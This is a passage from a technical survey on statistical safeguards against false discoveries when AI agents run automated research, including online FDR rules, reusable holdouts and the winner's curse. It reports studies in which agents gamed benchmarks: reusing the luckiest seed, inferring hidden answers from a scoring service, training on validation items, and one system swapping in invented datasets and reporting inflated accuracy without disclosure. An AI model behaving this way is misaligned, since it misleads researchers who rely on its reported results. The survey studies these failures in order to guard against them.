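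A limit on the number of candidates helps so much that an agent should set one even if it has to guess the number. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, describe how the agent can change the limit partway through by dividing the remaining α among the candidates still to come.

Newer rules set each test's share of the error allowance as the run goes on. In *e-GAI*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced e-LORD, which allocates a share of the remaining allowance to each test and adjusts that share after every result. Their second rule, e-SAFFRON, also avoids deducting from the allowance for tests whose e-values were fairly high. Both rules have more power than e-LOND, but they require each e-value to be valid given all the earlier decisions, which is a stronger condition than e-LOND's.

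### Evidence-Gated Research

These rules take a series of e-values as given. Guo's Evidence-Gated Research adds a procedure for producing them when every promotion changes the incumbent and therefore the next comparison. It works as follows:

1. The agent uses exploratory data to design a candidate, then freezes it, including its weights, prompt and settings.
2. The gate compares the candidate with the current incumbent on fresh data in several environments, such as clean and noisy inputs. The agent must name the environments beforehand, along with the smallest gain that counts in each.
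3. Each environment gives an e-value, and the lowest one becomes the candidate's overall e-value.
4. An online rule such as e-LOND sets the threshold. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent.
5. If the agent edits a candidate after seeing this evidence, the edited version counts as a new candidate, with new data and the next place in the series.

The candidate has to be better in every environment, so a promotion is false if the candidate falls short in even one. The e-value from that environment averages at most 1, and the overall e-value can't exceed it because it is the lowest across all environments. The overall e-value is therefore valid even if the results in different environments are related. It also stays valid when the incumbent changes, because the gate fixes each comparison before opening its data.

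The gate can also save data by testing one environment at a time and starting the next only if the candidate passes. In a replay of 600 comparisons between small neural networks, this method led to the same decisions as testing both environments in full, with 56% less data.

Guo's main simulation had two environments, development and audit. Some changes to the model helped in both, while others helped in development but did harm in audit. Each of the 5,000 runs had 20 steps, with 16 possible changes to choose from at each step.

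| Promotion rule | False share of promotions | Good candidates promoted | Final audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development average | 62% | 91% | 0.493 |
| Development only, with e-LOND | 62% | 46% | 0.489 |
| Averages in both environments | 3.4% | 87% | 0.705 |
| Evidence-Gated Research, best version | none seen | 25% | 0.657 |

Adding e-LOND to the development-only rule did not reduce the share of false promotions, because most of the candidates that the rule correctly identified as better in development were not better in the audit environment. Adding the second environment made by far the largest difference. Over only 20 steps, the uncorrected averages ended with a higher audit score than Guo's method, since an occasional false promotion lowered the score less than missing three quarters of the good candidates.

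The chance of at least one false promotion grows as a run gets longer. Guo repeated a valid two-environment test, without any correction, on a series of useless candidates. By step 500, 99.9% of the runs had at least one false promotion. If the tests were roughly independent, this implies an error rate of about 1.4% per candidate, which is well below a 5% limit but still amounts to about seven false promotions in 500 candidates.

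To compare online rules, Guo gave four of them the same e-values from series of 500 candidates, 5% of them good.

| Online rule | Good candidates promoted | Measured FDR |
|---|---|---|
| e-LORD | 89% | 0.06% |
| e-SAFFRON | 89% | 0.06% |
| e-LOND | 62% | 0.02% |
| Familywise | 42% | 0.02% |

e-LORD and e-LOND differ by about seven of the 25 good candidates in a typical series, and much of that difference probably comes from how they spread their error budgets. Guo's schedule for e-LOND allocates 64% of the budget to the first candidate and 92% to the first ten, leaving very little for the other 490. Zhang and colleagues suggest that e-LORD instead start by allocating a share of about one divided by the expected number of tests. They also show that e-LOND can reproduce e-LORD's decisions if it allocates its budget in the same pattern. An agent planning a long run should therefore give more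 attention to the schedule than to which of the two rules it uses.

All four measured rates are far below any limit an agent would normally set, which suggests that even the best of these rules could be less strict. Guo's evidence comes from simulations and small networks, including a set trained on handwritten digits. Nobody has yet shown how the method performs with language-model agents that propose their own experiments.

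### Is correction across candidates necessary?

ZayxShawn's PACE gate tests each candidate separately with a bet. ZayxShawn calls correction across rounds unnecessary and "over-conservative", while Guo treats it as an essential part of the gate. They agree on the mathematics, and ZayxShawn accepts that the expected number of false promotions can grow with each useless candidate tested.

The length of the runs explains part of the disagreement. In ZayxShawn's experiment with a planted improvement, the greedy rule scored 2,080 problems per run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each candidate took 40 problems, so a run had at most 52 candidates. Guo's series were about ten times as long. PACE also makes fewer errors on 40 problems than its 5% limit allows. If 10 to 20 of the problems are decisive, a useless candidate passes between 0.4% and 2% of the time. That comes to about one false promotion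 per run at most, so a correction could prevent few errors in ZayxShawn's experiments.

ZayxShawn also found that an online FDR rule missed real gains. At α = 1%, it missed the planted improvement entirely. At 5% with only 20 test problems, it recovered 41 points on average, while PACE gained 58. The small test set probably explains much of this. An improvement of 57 points on 20 problems gives the candidate about 11 more wins than losses, and even 11 straight wins raise PACE's money only to 86. Under e-LOND with the schedule $1/(t(t+1))$, the second candidate needs 120. The results are good evidence against combining a strict correction with a tiny test set, but they don't show that correction has to lose real gains. With more data and a better schedule, e-LORD kept 89% of the good candidates in Guo's series.

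The remaining difference is how much harm a false promotion does. In ZayxShawn's experiments, a typical one adds a useless line to a prompt, which a later edit can remove. ZayxShawn accepts that the right balance depends on the harm from each kind of error, and advises a looser limit where missing an improvement is worse than adopting a useless change. Statistical correction is easier to justify in alignment research, where a false promotion usually does more harm.

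An agent could use an uncorrected gate to choose finalists, then test them on new data and correct only across them. With at most 20 finalists, a familywise limit of 5% requires an e-value of 400, compared with 3,000 for 150 candidates. A candidate that wins 60% of decisive items would then need about 300 decisive items instead of 400, and only the finalists need that many.

### False discoveries about how models behave

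AI agents also search for patterns in other models' behaviour, for example to find out when a model fails. An agent may see a few striking answers and report a general pattern that doesn't exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often this happens.

The Google DeepMind team used five tasks, two with text and three with images. In one, the agent had to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for situations in which an image generator favours cats of a certain colour. The team then retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of reported patterns that were false. Estimated FDRs were between 40% and nearly 100% for methods that relied on the agent's own judgement, including asking the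 model about itself and using an investigator agent that kept a research log.

To reduce these errors, the researchers ran the search on half of the queries and tested its findings on the other half. They then applied *eBH*, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. With $K$ hypotheses and an FDR limit of $\alpha$, it accepts the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of those e-values are at least $K/(\alpha k)$. At α = 10% and 20 hypotheses, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, but five together need only 40 each. This approach lowered the FDR to around 10%, though it exceeded the limit on some tasks, possibly because some reported patterns were too vague to test properly. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%.

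Part of that loss occurs because eBH needs a limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts, and a higher limit makes every threshold stricter. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. This would normally break the guarantee, because the agent could use earlier results to decide how many more hypotheses to test. DISCO prevents this by showing the agent only a coarse category for each e-value, such as "low" or "high". It also stops testing a hypothesis after a set number of rounds (three in the experiments) or once its e-value is high enough (50 in the experiments). DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods with FDR guarantees, and its estimated FDR stayed within the 10% limit.

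DISCO doesn't need an online rule because its list of behaviours can be chosen at the end of the search. An agent that builds each candidate on the last one promoted has to make decisions during the search. It could still use DISCO or eBH on a batch of candidates that it compares with the same incumbent.

Madras and colleagues also tested a rule that limited error only for each decision, accepting a hypothesis as soon as its e-value reached $1/\alpha$. In simulations where real patterns were rare, its FDR exceeded α. It did reasonably well on the generative models, and they suggest it as an option when nobody needs a guarantee. The language models in those experiments may have proposed mostly plausible patterns, leaving fewer false ones to accept. An agent can't assume the same about its own ideas unless it has retested enough of them to know how many are real.

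## Reusing the same benchmark to guide and to judge the search

Corrections for a long series of tests, including online control of the false discovery rate, work only if the evidence for each candidate is already valid. The simplest way to ensure this is to test each candidate on data that played no part in its design. Anthropic's August agents had no such data during their search, because the leaderboard that guided their proposals was based on the same benchmarks used to judge them. *Adaptive dependence* arises when earlier results on a benchmark shape the candidates later tested on it. It can cause false promotions even at a gate that corrects for every test the agent runs.

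### Why counting the tests is not enough

Suppose an agent has a benchmark of 2,000 items and 100 small changes to a training recipe, none of which makes any real difference. Each change flips the result on ten items, and each flip is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The agent tests the changes one at a time and combines those that raise the score into a single candidate. About 38 of them do, by about three items on average. If the changes affect different items, the candidate beats the original recipe by about 123 items, or 6 percentage points, but on new items its lead would average zero.

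The agent has run 101 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would test the last candidate at a level of 5%/101. Passing at that level requires a lead of about 64 items, and the useless candidate's lead is nearly twice that.

The correction would have worked if the agent had listed all 101 candidates before seeing any scores. But the agent chose the last candidate based on the first 100 scores, so different test items could have led it to any of $2^{100}$ combinations of changes. Correcting for all of them would require a lead of about 220 items, which would rule out the useless candidate but also most real improvements.

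Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1983, when David Freedman simulated data with no real relationships, picked out the variables that looked significant, and ran a regression on them using the same data. The regression wrongly showed significant relationships. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, cite this simulation and note that standard corrections apply only when the set of hypotheses doesn't depend on the data that will test them.

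### Counting what the agent could have learned

An agent that has received $k$ bits of feedback could have seen at most $2^k$ different messages, so it could propose at most $2^k$ different candidates next. Suppose any one useless candidate, fixed in advance, has probability $\beta$ of passing a test. Dwork and colleagues show that the probability that the test wrongly passes the candidate the agent proposes is then at most $2^k\beta$.

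The table applies this argument to an agent that has tried one candidate in each of 49 rounds and is now testing its fiftieth. The benchmark has 2,000 items, the two models disagree on 24% of them, and the chance of a false promotion in this round must stay below 5%.

| Feedback after each round | Possible histories | Lead needed in round 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 points |
| Promotions only, two so far | 1,176 | 4.3 |
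| Whether the candidate beat the best so far | about 560 trillion | 9 |
| Exact score | about $10^{162}$ | impossible |

In the last row, even a candidate that won all 480 decisive items would fail. These figures assume the worst case, in which the agent gets as much information as possible out of every reply, because the guarantee has to hold for every agent. An ordinary agent probably learns far less from an exact score.

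### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed a *reusable holdout*, a way to consult held-out data many times without overfitting to it. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. If a model scores about the same on both sets, the program confirms only that. If the scores differ, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out score with random noise added. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's record. The number of queries the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

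Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, addressed the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly against the same hidden answers. Their leaderboard works as follows:

1. It scores each new submission on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
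3. Otherwise, the entrant sees the previous best score again.

An entrant who makes a small change therefore can't tell whether it helped by luck, did harm or had no effect. Since a score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, a short record of when the score improved and to what value captures the whole history. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) also attributes the Ladder's guarantee to the length of this record.

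With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most of the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k}$. Blum and Hardt's bound is still loose. For 150 submissions on 10,000 items, it guarantees only that the best score is within about 15 points of the truth, even with a well-chosen step. The Ladder did better than this in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On submissions from a contest on the competition platform Kaggle, the two leaderboards were nearly identical because the entrants had hardly overfitted.

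Parallel agents weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder and they share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Twelve agents that share a forum resemble one participant with twelve accounts. A single Ladder for the whole team would avoid this, because all the agents would see the same sequence of replies.

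### An error budget for every possible history

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same counting argument to build a promotion gate. The method, REUSE, keeps one evaluation set for the whole run. In each round the agent proposes $K$ candidates, and the gate compares each with the incumbent, counting only the decisive items. The agent learns which candidate the gate promoted, if any, but never sees a score from the evaluation set. It can use separate development data without limit.

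False promotions can arise in three ways. The gate may pick the luckiest of several candidates in a round, it may make a mistake in one of many rounds, or the agent may adapt its candidates to earlier results. REUSE covers all three by dividing α among every comparison that could occur. If the gate has made $p$ promotions before round $t$, each candidate in that round may use this much of α:

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{K\,H_{t,p}} \cdot \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}, \qquad H_{t,p} = K^p\binom{t-1}{p}$$

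The fraction with $t$ divides α among the rounds, and the fraction with $p$ divides it among the possible numbers of promotions. The first fraction sums to 1 over all rounds, and the second sums to 1 over all numbers of promotions. $H_{t,p}$ is the number of possible histories, because the $p$ promotions could have happened in any of $\binom{t-1}{p}$ sets of earlier rounds, and each time the gate could have chosen any of $K$ candidates. The formula also divides by $K$ because each history leads to $K$ new candidates.

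The proof has three steps:

1. Fix everything that doesn't depend on the evaluation set, such as the development data and the agent's random numbers. Each possible history of decisions then determines the incumbent and the next $K$ candidates.
2. Each of these comparisons involves two systems chosen without reference to the evaluation items, so an ordinary test at level $\delta_{t,p}$ is valid for it.
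3. Adding up the error probabilities over all rounds, histories and candidates gives at most α. The comparisons that the agent really makes are among them.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is therefore a real improvement. This familywise guarantee holds however the agent chooses its candidates. It requires that the evaluation set influence the search only through the gate's decisions, so it fails if the agent finds another way to read the scores.

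If the two systems disagree on a share $d$ of items, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

The logarithm contains a 2 because REUSE uses half of each budget for the test and half for estimating the size of the gain. The table uses eight candidates per round, 2,000 items and α = 5%.

| | Possible histories | Budget per candidate | Smallest gain, 24% disagreement | Smallest gain, 10% disagreement |
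|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.16% | 4.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Round 50, no promotions yet | 1 | 0.00012% | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Round 50, after two promotions | 75,264 | $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ | 8.1 | 5.2 |

Between the first row and the last, the budget shrinks by a factor of nearly 600 million, but the detectable gain only doubles, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. The formula is slightly pessimistic: at 24% disagreement, a measured lead about half a point smaller is enough to pass the exact test. Splitting the 2,000 items into 50 fresh sets of 40 would be much worse. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 candidates, a candidate would need a lead of about 28 points, more than the 24 points it could gain by winning every decisive item.

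An agent that sees only promotions can still learn a little about which useless changes the benchmark happens to favour, and combine those changes later. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of gates similar to theirs, an agent designed to do this will eventually cause a false promotion unless the gate requires more evidence as promotions accumulate. The required increase is close to the one in REUSE, so a gate of this kind needs most of that increase to protect against every possible agent.

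The method needs large benchmarks. On 200 items, about the average size in the August system, an agent that submitted one candidate for testing in each of 160 rounds and had five promoted could detect only gains above roughly 30 points by the end. If it screened its ideas on development data and used the evaluation set only ten times, with three promotions so far, the limit would fall to about 19 points. With the same ten uses and three promotions on 2,000 items, the limit would be about 6 points.

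### Thirty runs on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the task of predicting, from a table of forest data, whether a patch of land has a particular type of tree cover. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program, such as a different learning rate or another subset of the data columns. They tested each gate in 60 runs of 200 rounds, 30 with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 with 10,000. They then checked whether each promotion was a real improvement on a separate set of 50,000 items that no gate or agent had used.

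| Gate | Promotions per run, 2,000 items | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 items | Final gain, 2,000 items | False promotions in 30 runs, 10,000 items | Final gain, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points | 71 | 7.2 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 candidates | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.9 |
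| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.2 |

With 2,000 items, promoting the best of eight candidates without a test produced a false promotion 19% of the time. REUSE made no false promotions, but neither did the Bonferroni gate, which showed the agent every score and didn't account for adaptive dependence. Even a plain 5% test for each candidate removed nearly all false promotions. These results don't support Sun and colleagues' explanation that REUSE succeeded because it controls adaptive dependence.

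REUSE also had a different search procedure. Its agent built up changes on 20,000 development items and submitted a candidate only when the improvement there was clear, so each promotion combined several changes into a larger gain that was easier to detect. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the evaluation set about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues tested a version that submitted one candidate in every round, it made only one promotion per run with 2,000 items, slightly fewer than the Bonferroni gate. REUSE's good result at that size is probably due in large part to the development data.

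The test still helped when the screening was weak. With only 500 development items and a lower bar for submitting, REUSE rejected all nine useless or harmful candidates that reached it over ten runs. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

REUSE and the best-of-eight rule ended with almost the same accuracy, differing by 0.02 points (standard error 0.25). If the only aim was an accurate final program, the 75 false promotions did very little harm. The worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, the agent could undo a bad change in a later round, and the 315 real improvements outweighed the mistakes. But a developer who treats each promotion as a finding about what works would be wrong about one in five of them.

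This second problem matters more in alignment research, where other agents build on promoted methods. A later round also can't correct a mistake if the harm doesn't show up on the benchmark. The forest experiment couldn't test for such harm because the 50,000 items came from the same dataset as the evaluation set.

REUSE also compares the final program with the first one to calculate a lower limit on the total gain, for developers who want to know how much progress to believe. The limit averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 items and 5.3 with 10,000, when the true gains were about 7.

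### Why agents may overfit less than the theory allows

Researchers have reused well-known machine-learning benchmarks for years, yet later tests on new data found that most of the improvements were real. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest this is because successful methods usually combine familiar choices, so an expert could describe them in very few words. A description that short can't hold much information about individual test items.

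They tested this in June 2026 with agents running on Claude Opus and eight datasets, covering tables, images, language modelling and reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. One agent searched for a good training method, guided by its scores on a validation set. Another summarised the method in at most 32 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then trained a model using this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code. The fresh agent came within 5% of the first agent's score or beat it at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had reached a new best.

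An empty summary gave results close to the first agent's earliest attempt, so the 32 tokens carried useful information. One language model with about 30 non-standard settings kept its performance with a 16-token summary but lost it with an eight-token one.

In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did as well as an agent that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. An agent evidently doesn't need exact scores to choose well among ordinary training methods, so withholding them may do little harm to the search. This supports the way REUSE restricts feedback, but it also suggests that the agents that saw exact scores weren't using them to overfit.

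The validation sets had at least 5,000 items, which limits how far these results apply to small alignment benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues limited each run to 50 attempts and seven improvements. With 5,000 items, their general formula guarantees that the score after the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of the true score, and the differences they observed were at most 1.9 points. With 200 items, the same formula guarantees only that the score is within 23 points. For 32-token summaries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the guarantee allows an error of about 20 points even on 5,000 items, so the support for short summaries comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

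Bertran and colleagues also tried to make agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation performance at all costs and letting them read the validation data directly. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data, mainly because the agents trained on the validation items. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the instruction alone would cause overfitting in an agent that sees only scores.

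The fresh agents failed to reproduce the gains at all 38 of these checkpoints, even with summaries of 128 tokens. They also failed at 6 of the 64 others. A developer could run the same check on an alignment agent by giving a short description of its best method to a fresh agent that has never seen the benchmark scores. The check would easily miss slight overfitting, since Bertran and colleagues set their thresholds at 5% and 10%. It also can't expose a flawed benchmark, because a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark may take only one sentence to describe.

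### Fixing each analysis before its data arrive

Adaptive dependence can also arise when the agent keeps the experiment the same but changes how it analyses the results. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often this leads to false findings. They built experiments from real databases, such as records of book reviews and motor races, and randomly assigned each unit, such as a customer or driver, to a treatment that did nothing. A language model then had ten rounds to improve the analysis by adjusting for information from before the experiment, such as how much each customer had spent, which makes the estimate of the treatment effect more precise.

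He et al. had eleven models each analyse 240 experiments. In one condition, the model saw the estimated effect and p-value from the complete data after each analysis it tried, then chose which analysis to report. In the other, the data came in ten batches, and the model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing the results. It could use those results only to improve its analysis of later batches. They call this rule *Lock Before Reveal*.

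| Condition | False positives, range across models | All models together |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the complete data | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Each analysis fixed before its batch | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| First analysis only, no search | | 7.5% |

The tests should have had a 5% error rate, but even the analysis chosen without any search had 7.5%. The search added nearly 4 percentage points, and fixing the analyses in advance removed that increase. The increase came from selecting among results, not from the analyses the models proposed. When He and colleagues ran all the analyses proposed under the locking rule on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

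The rate stayed far below the 40% expected from ten independent tests, probably because all ten analyses used the same outcomes and usually produced similar results. These models also weren't doing everything they could to find a significant result.

The locking rule uses every batch first as evidence and then to guide the next analysis. Setting aside three of the ten batches for the search would also keep the result valid, but those three could not then be used as evidence. In experiments with a real effect, the locked analyses gave confidence intervals 17–19% narrower than setting batches aside did.

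An alignment agent could follow the same rule when improving its analysis of a comparison between two fixed models, for example by adjusting for each conversation's difficulty. If it also changes the model after every batch, it still needs fresh data to judge the last version.

### Limits on the number of submissions

A simpler safeguard is to limit how often the agent can request a score. The April system had no limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and built the next generation of models on the luckiest one. Others used the scoring service to infer information about the hidden answers.

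Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed this behaviour only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits returned. The counting argument helps explain why, since a cap reduces the number of replies but not how much each one reveals. Ten exact scores on a 2,000-item test can carry up to 110 bits, as much information as 110 yes-or-no answers.

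Limiting what each reply reveals is therefore likely to work better than limiting the number of replies. The reply also needs to stay the same unless the gain exceeds some margin. In Bertran and colleagues' one-bit version, a gain on a single item is enough to change the reply, while the Ladder's fixed step and REUSE's significance test both hide a change that small.

None of these limits would have stopped the agents from exploiting patterns in the April data unrelated to the intended problem. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that relied on such patterns also did well on the harder test questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside to catch them. REUSE would have promoted those methods correctly by its own standard, since it guarantees improvement only on more items of the same kind. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets from different fields,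 then testing the resulting methods on new ones.

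## How selection makes reported gains too large

Strict gates and limits on benchmark feedback make false promotions rarer, but an agent that promotes the right candidate can still overestimate its gain. Candidates pass partly because of lucky measurements, so their recorded gains are too large on average, as in trials stopped early for benefit. Statisticians call this *selection bias* or the *winner's curse*.

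### A right choice with a wrong number

Suppose method A would average 62% over many tests and method B would average 60%. If B scores 65% by luck on one test and A scores 61%, the agent picks the wrong method and records a score 5 points too high. If A scores the 65% instead, the agent picks the right method, but the recorded score is still 3 points too high.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes these two errors. The loss from a wrong choice is the *regret*, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Here it is 2 points if the agent picks B and zero if it picks A. Regret depends only on which option the experimenter picks, so a correction that lowers the winner's score without changing the choice doesn't reduce it. The inflated score causes harm later, when someone uses it to plan the next experiment, compare the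 method with a rival or judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

Now take a method with a true gain of 2 points, measured with a standard error of 2, at a gate that requires a gain of 4. The method passes only if luck adds at least 2 points, which happens 16% of the time. When it does pass, the average recorded gain is

$$2 + 2 \times \frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 2 + 2 \times 1.53 \approx 5$$

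where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The promotion is correct, but the recorded gain is two and a half times the true one. The next table repeats the calculation for other true gains.

| True gain | Chance of passing | Average recorded gain if the method passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 16% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.6 |
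| 6 | 84% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 98% | 8.1 |

A useless method that passes has a reported gain almost as large as that of a passing method with a true gain of 4 points. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the upward bias in reported gains typically grows with the noise and the pass mark, and shrinks as the true effect grows. Raising the pass mark therefore lets fewer useless methods through but further exaggerates the gains of the modest ones that still pass.

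### The best of 150

Picking the top entry on a leaderboard inflates its reported gain, just as a pass mark does. Suppose an agent scores 150 equally good methods, each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as on a 200-item benchmark. The highest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.65, so the top method looks about 9 points better than it is.

That figure assumes that each method answers its own set of items. In practice they usually all answer the same ones. If those items happen to be easy, every score rises together, and a rise that all the methods share can't put one ahead of another. Only the items on which the methods differ can do that. If two methods disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ items, the expected excess of the best of 150 is about

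$$2.65\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

| Share of the 200 items on which two methods disagree | Expected excess of the best of 150 |
|---|---|
| 48% (unrelated mistakes, both 60% correct) | 9 points |
| 24% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 3.0 |

Testing every method on the same items does not remove luck in training or marking, which differs from method to method. An easy set of items can still make all 150 scores too high, although comparing them with the untrained model's score on the same items removes much of that error.

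Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this kind of search with identical candidates that answered the same 500 items. The best score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with fifty. They then compared the best scores of two equally good systems, one with fifty candidates and the other with three. The one with fifty scored higher 94% of the time.

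The same imbalance affects the comparison between agents and human researchers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The humans submitted 30 ideas for seven alignment failures, or about four each. If all the ideas had been equally good, with independent noise of 3.5 points, the best of 150 would still have beaten the best of four by nearly 6 points on average. So some of the agents' lead was probably luck, though the published comparison doesn't show how much.

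### Optimistic drift

*Optimistic drift* is the growing gap between claimed and true progress over a chain of promotions. If $\hat g_i$ is the gain that the agent records at promotion $i$ and $g_i$ is the true gain, the drift after $K$ promotions is

$$D_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (\hat g_i - g_i)$$

The errors in this sum don't cancel, even partly, as ordinary measurement errors would, because each gain is included only if its measured value was high enough to pass the gate.

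The gate in the first example has a standard error of 2 points and a pass mark of 4. If one candidate in ten has a true gain of 2 points and the rest have none, the average promoted candidate has a recorded gain of 4.9 points but a true gain of 0.9. After ten promotions, the agent would typically have reported about 49 points of progress when the true total was about 9.

Using fresh data at every gate keeps the individual decisions valid, but each recorded gain is still inflated by selection. An agent can see this in its own log, because a new incumbent will usually score lower in its next comparison than it did when it won. In this example the drop averages about 2 points, since roughly half of the 4-point excess came from a lucky score for the candidate and half from an unlucky one for the old incumbent.

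The sum behaves differently if the agent never measures the incumbent again and compares each candidate with the incumbent's recorded score. The intermediate scores then cancel:

$$(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_K - s_{K-1}) = s_K - s_0$$

Only the luck in the last score remains in the reported gain, as in the best-of-150 example, however many promotions there were. But a lucky incumbent keeps its inflated score, which blocks real improvements. If the agent also uses one benchmark throughout, it can fit its candidates to that benchmark's items, which inflates the last score further.

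To measure total progress without drift, the agent can compare the last version with the first on data that no step has used. The error of this comparison averages zero and does not grow with the number of promotions. In the example, the agent would find a gain of 9 points, give or take 2, instead of 49. The agent has to choose the version beforehand and run the comparison only once, because running it after every promotion and quoting the largest result would again inflate the gain through selection.

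Internet companies face the same problem when they add up the measured effects of all the product changes they launched in a year. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that such totals can be severely biased, even with an infinite number of experiments. The bias also distorts the choice of a promotion rule. Accepting every positive measurement, however noisy, always gives the highest total of recorded gains, so an agent that chose its rule by that total would stop filtering out noisy results.

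### Choosing what to report by test score

Some automated research systems make this selection by design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a research task and produce a finished paper. Both run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to choose which one to develop or report. That step has access to the results on the test set.

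To find out whether the test results influenced the choice, Luo and colleagues gave each system a made-up task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. From each of 20 projects they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the order of the test results and changed nothing else, so the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result. Each system chose 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the altered ones.

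| System | Test results | Chose the best on validation | Chose the worst on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Both systems clearly used the test results, and The AI Scientist v2 did so more. This does not make their choices bad, since a careful researcher would also hesitate over a method that does well in validation and badly in testing. But once a test score has been used to select a method, it is no longer an unbiased measure of how good that method is.

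Luo and colleagues did not measure how much the reported scores were inflated. With their 10,000 test items, choosing the best of five equally good methods would inflate its score by only about half a point, compared with nearly 4 points with 200 items. Replacing the data caused a larger inflation. In four of 20 runs on data with deliberately wrong labels, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with smaller or invented datasets and reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%, although the wrong labels limited the achievable accuracy on the supplied data to 70% or 80%. Its papers did not always mention the replacement.

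A reader can rarely detect selection from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether projects had reported only their most favourable results. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues selected methods on one test and measured them on another. They chose among the leading methods using the held-out benchmark, which they describe as a validation set for that choice. They then tested the chosen methods in Petri's simulated conversations, which had played no part in the selection. The chosen methods beat the untrained model there on almost every failure and conversation length. For the claim that the agents' methods beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, they used the top method on the leaderboard,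 whose place did not depend on its held-out score. Neither result therefore has the best-of-150 bias.

### Luck or failure to transfer

A gain can also shrink because the method works less well somewhere else. If a method's reported gain falls when a developer tries it in a new setting, the drop has two parts:

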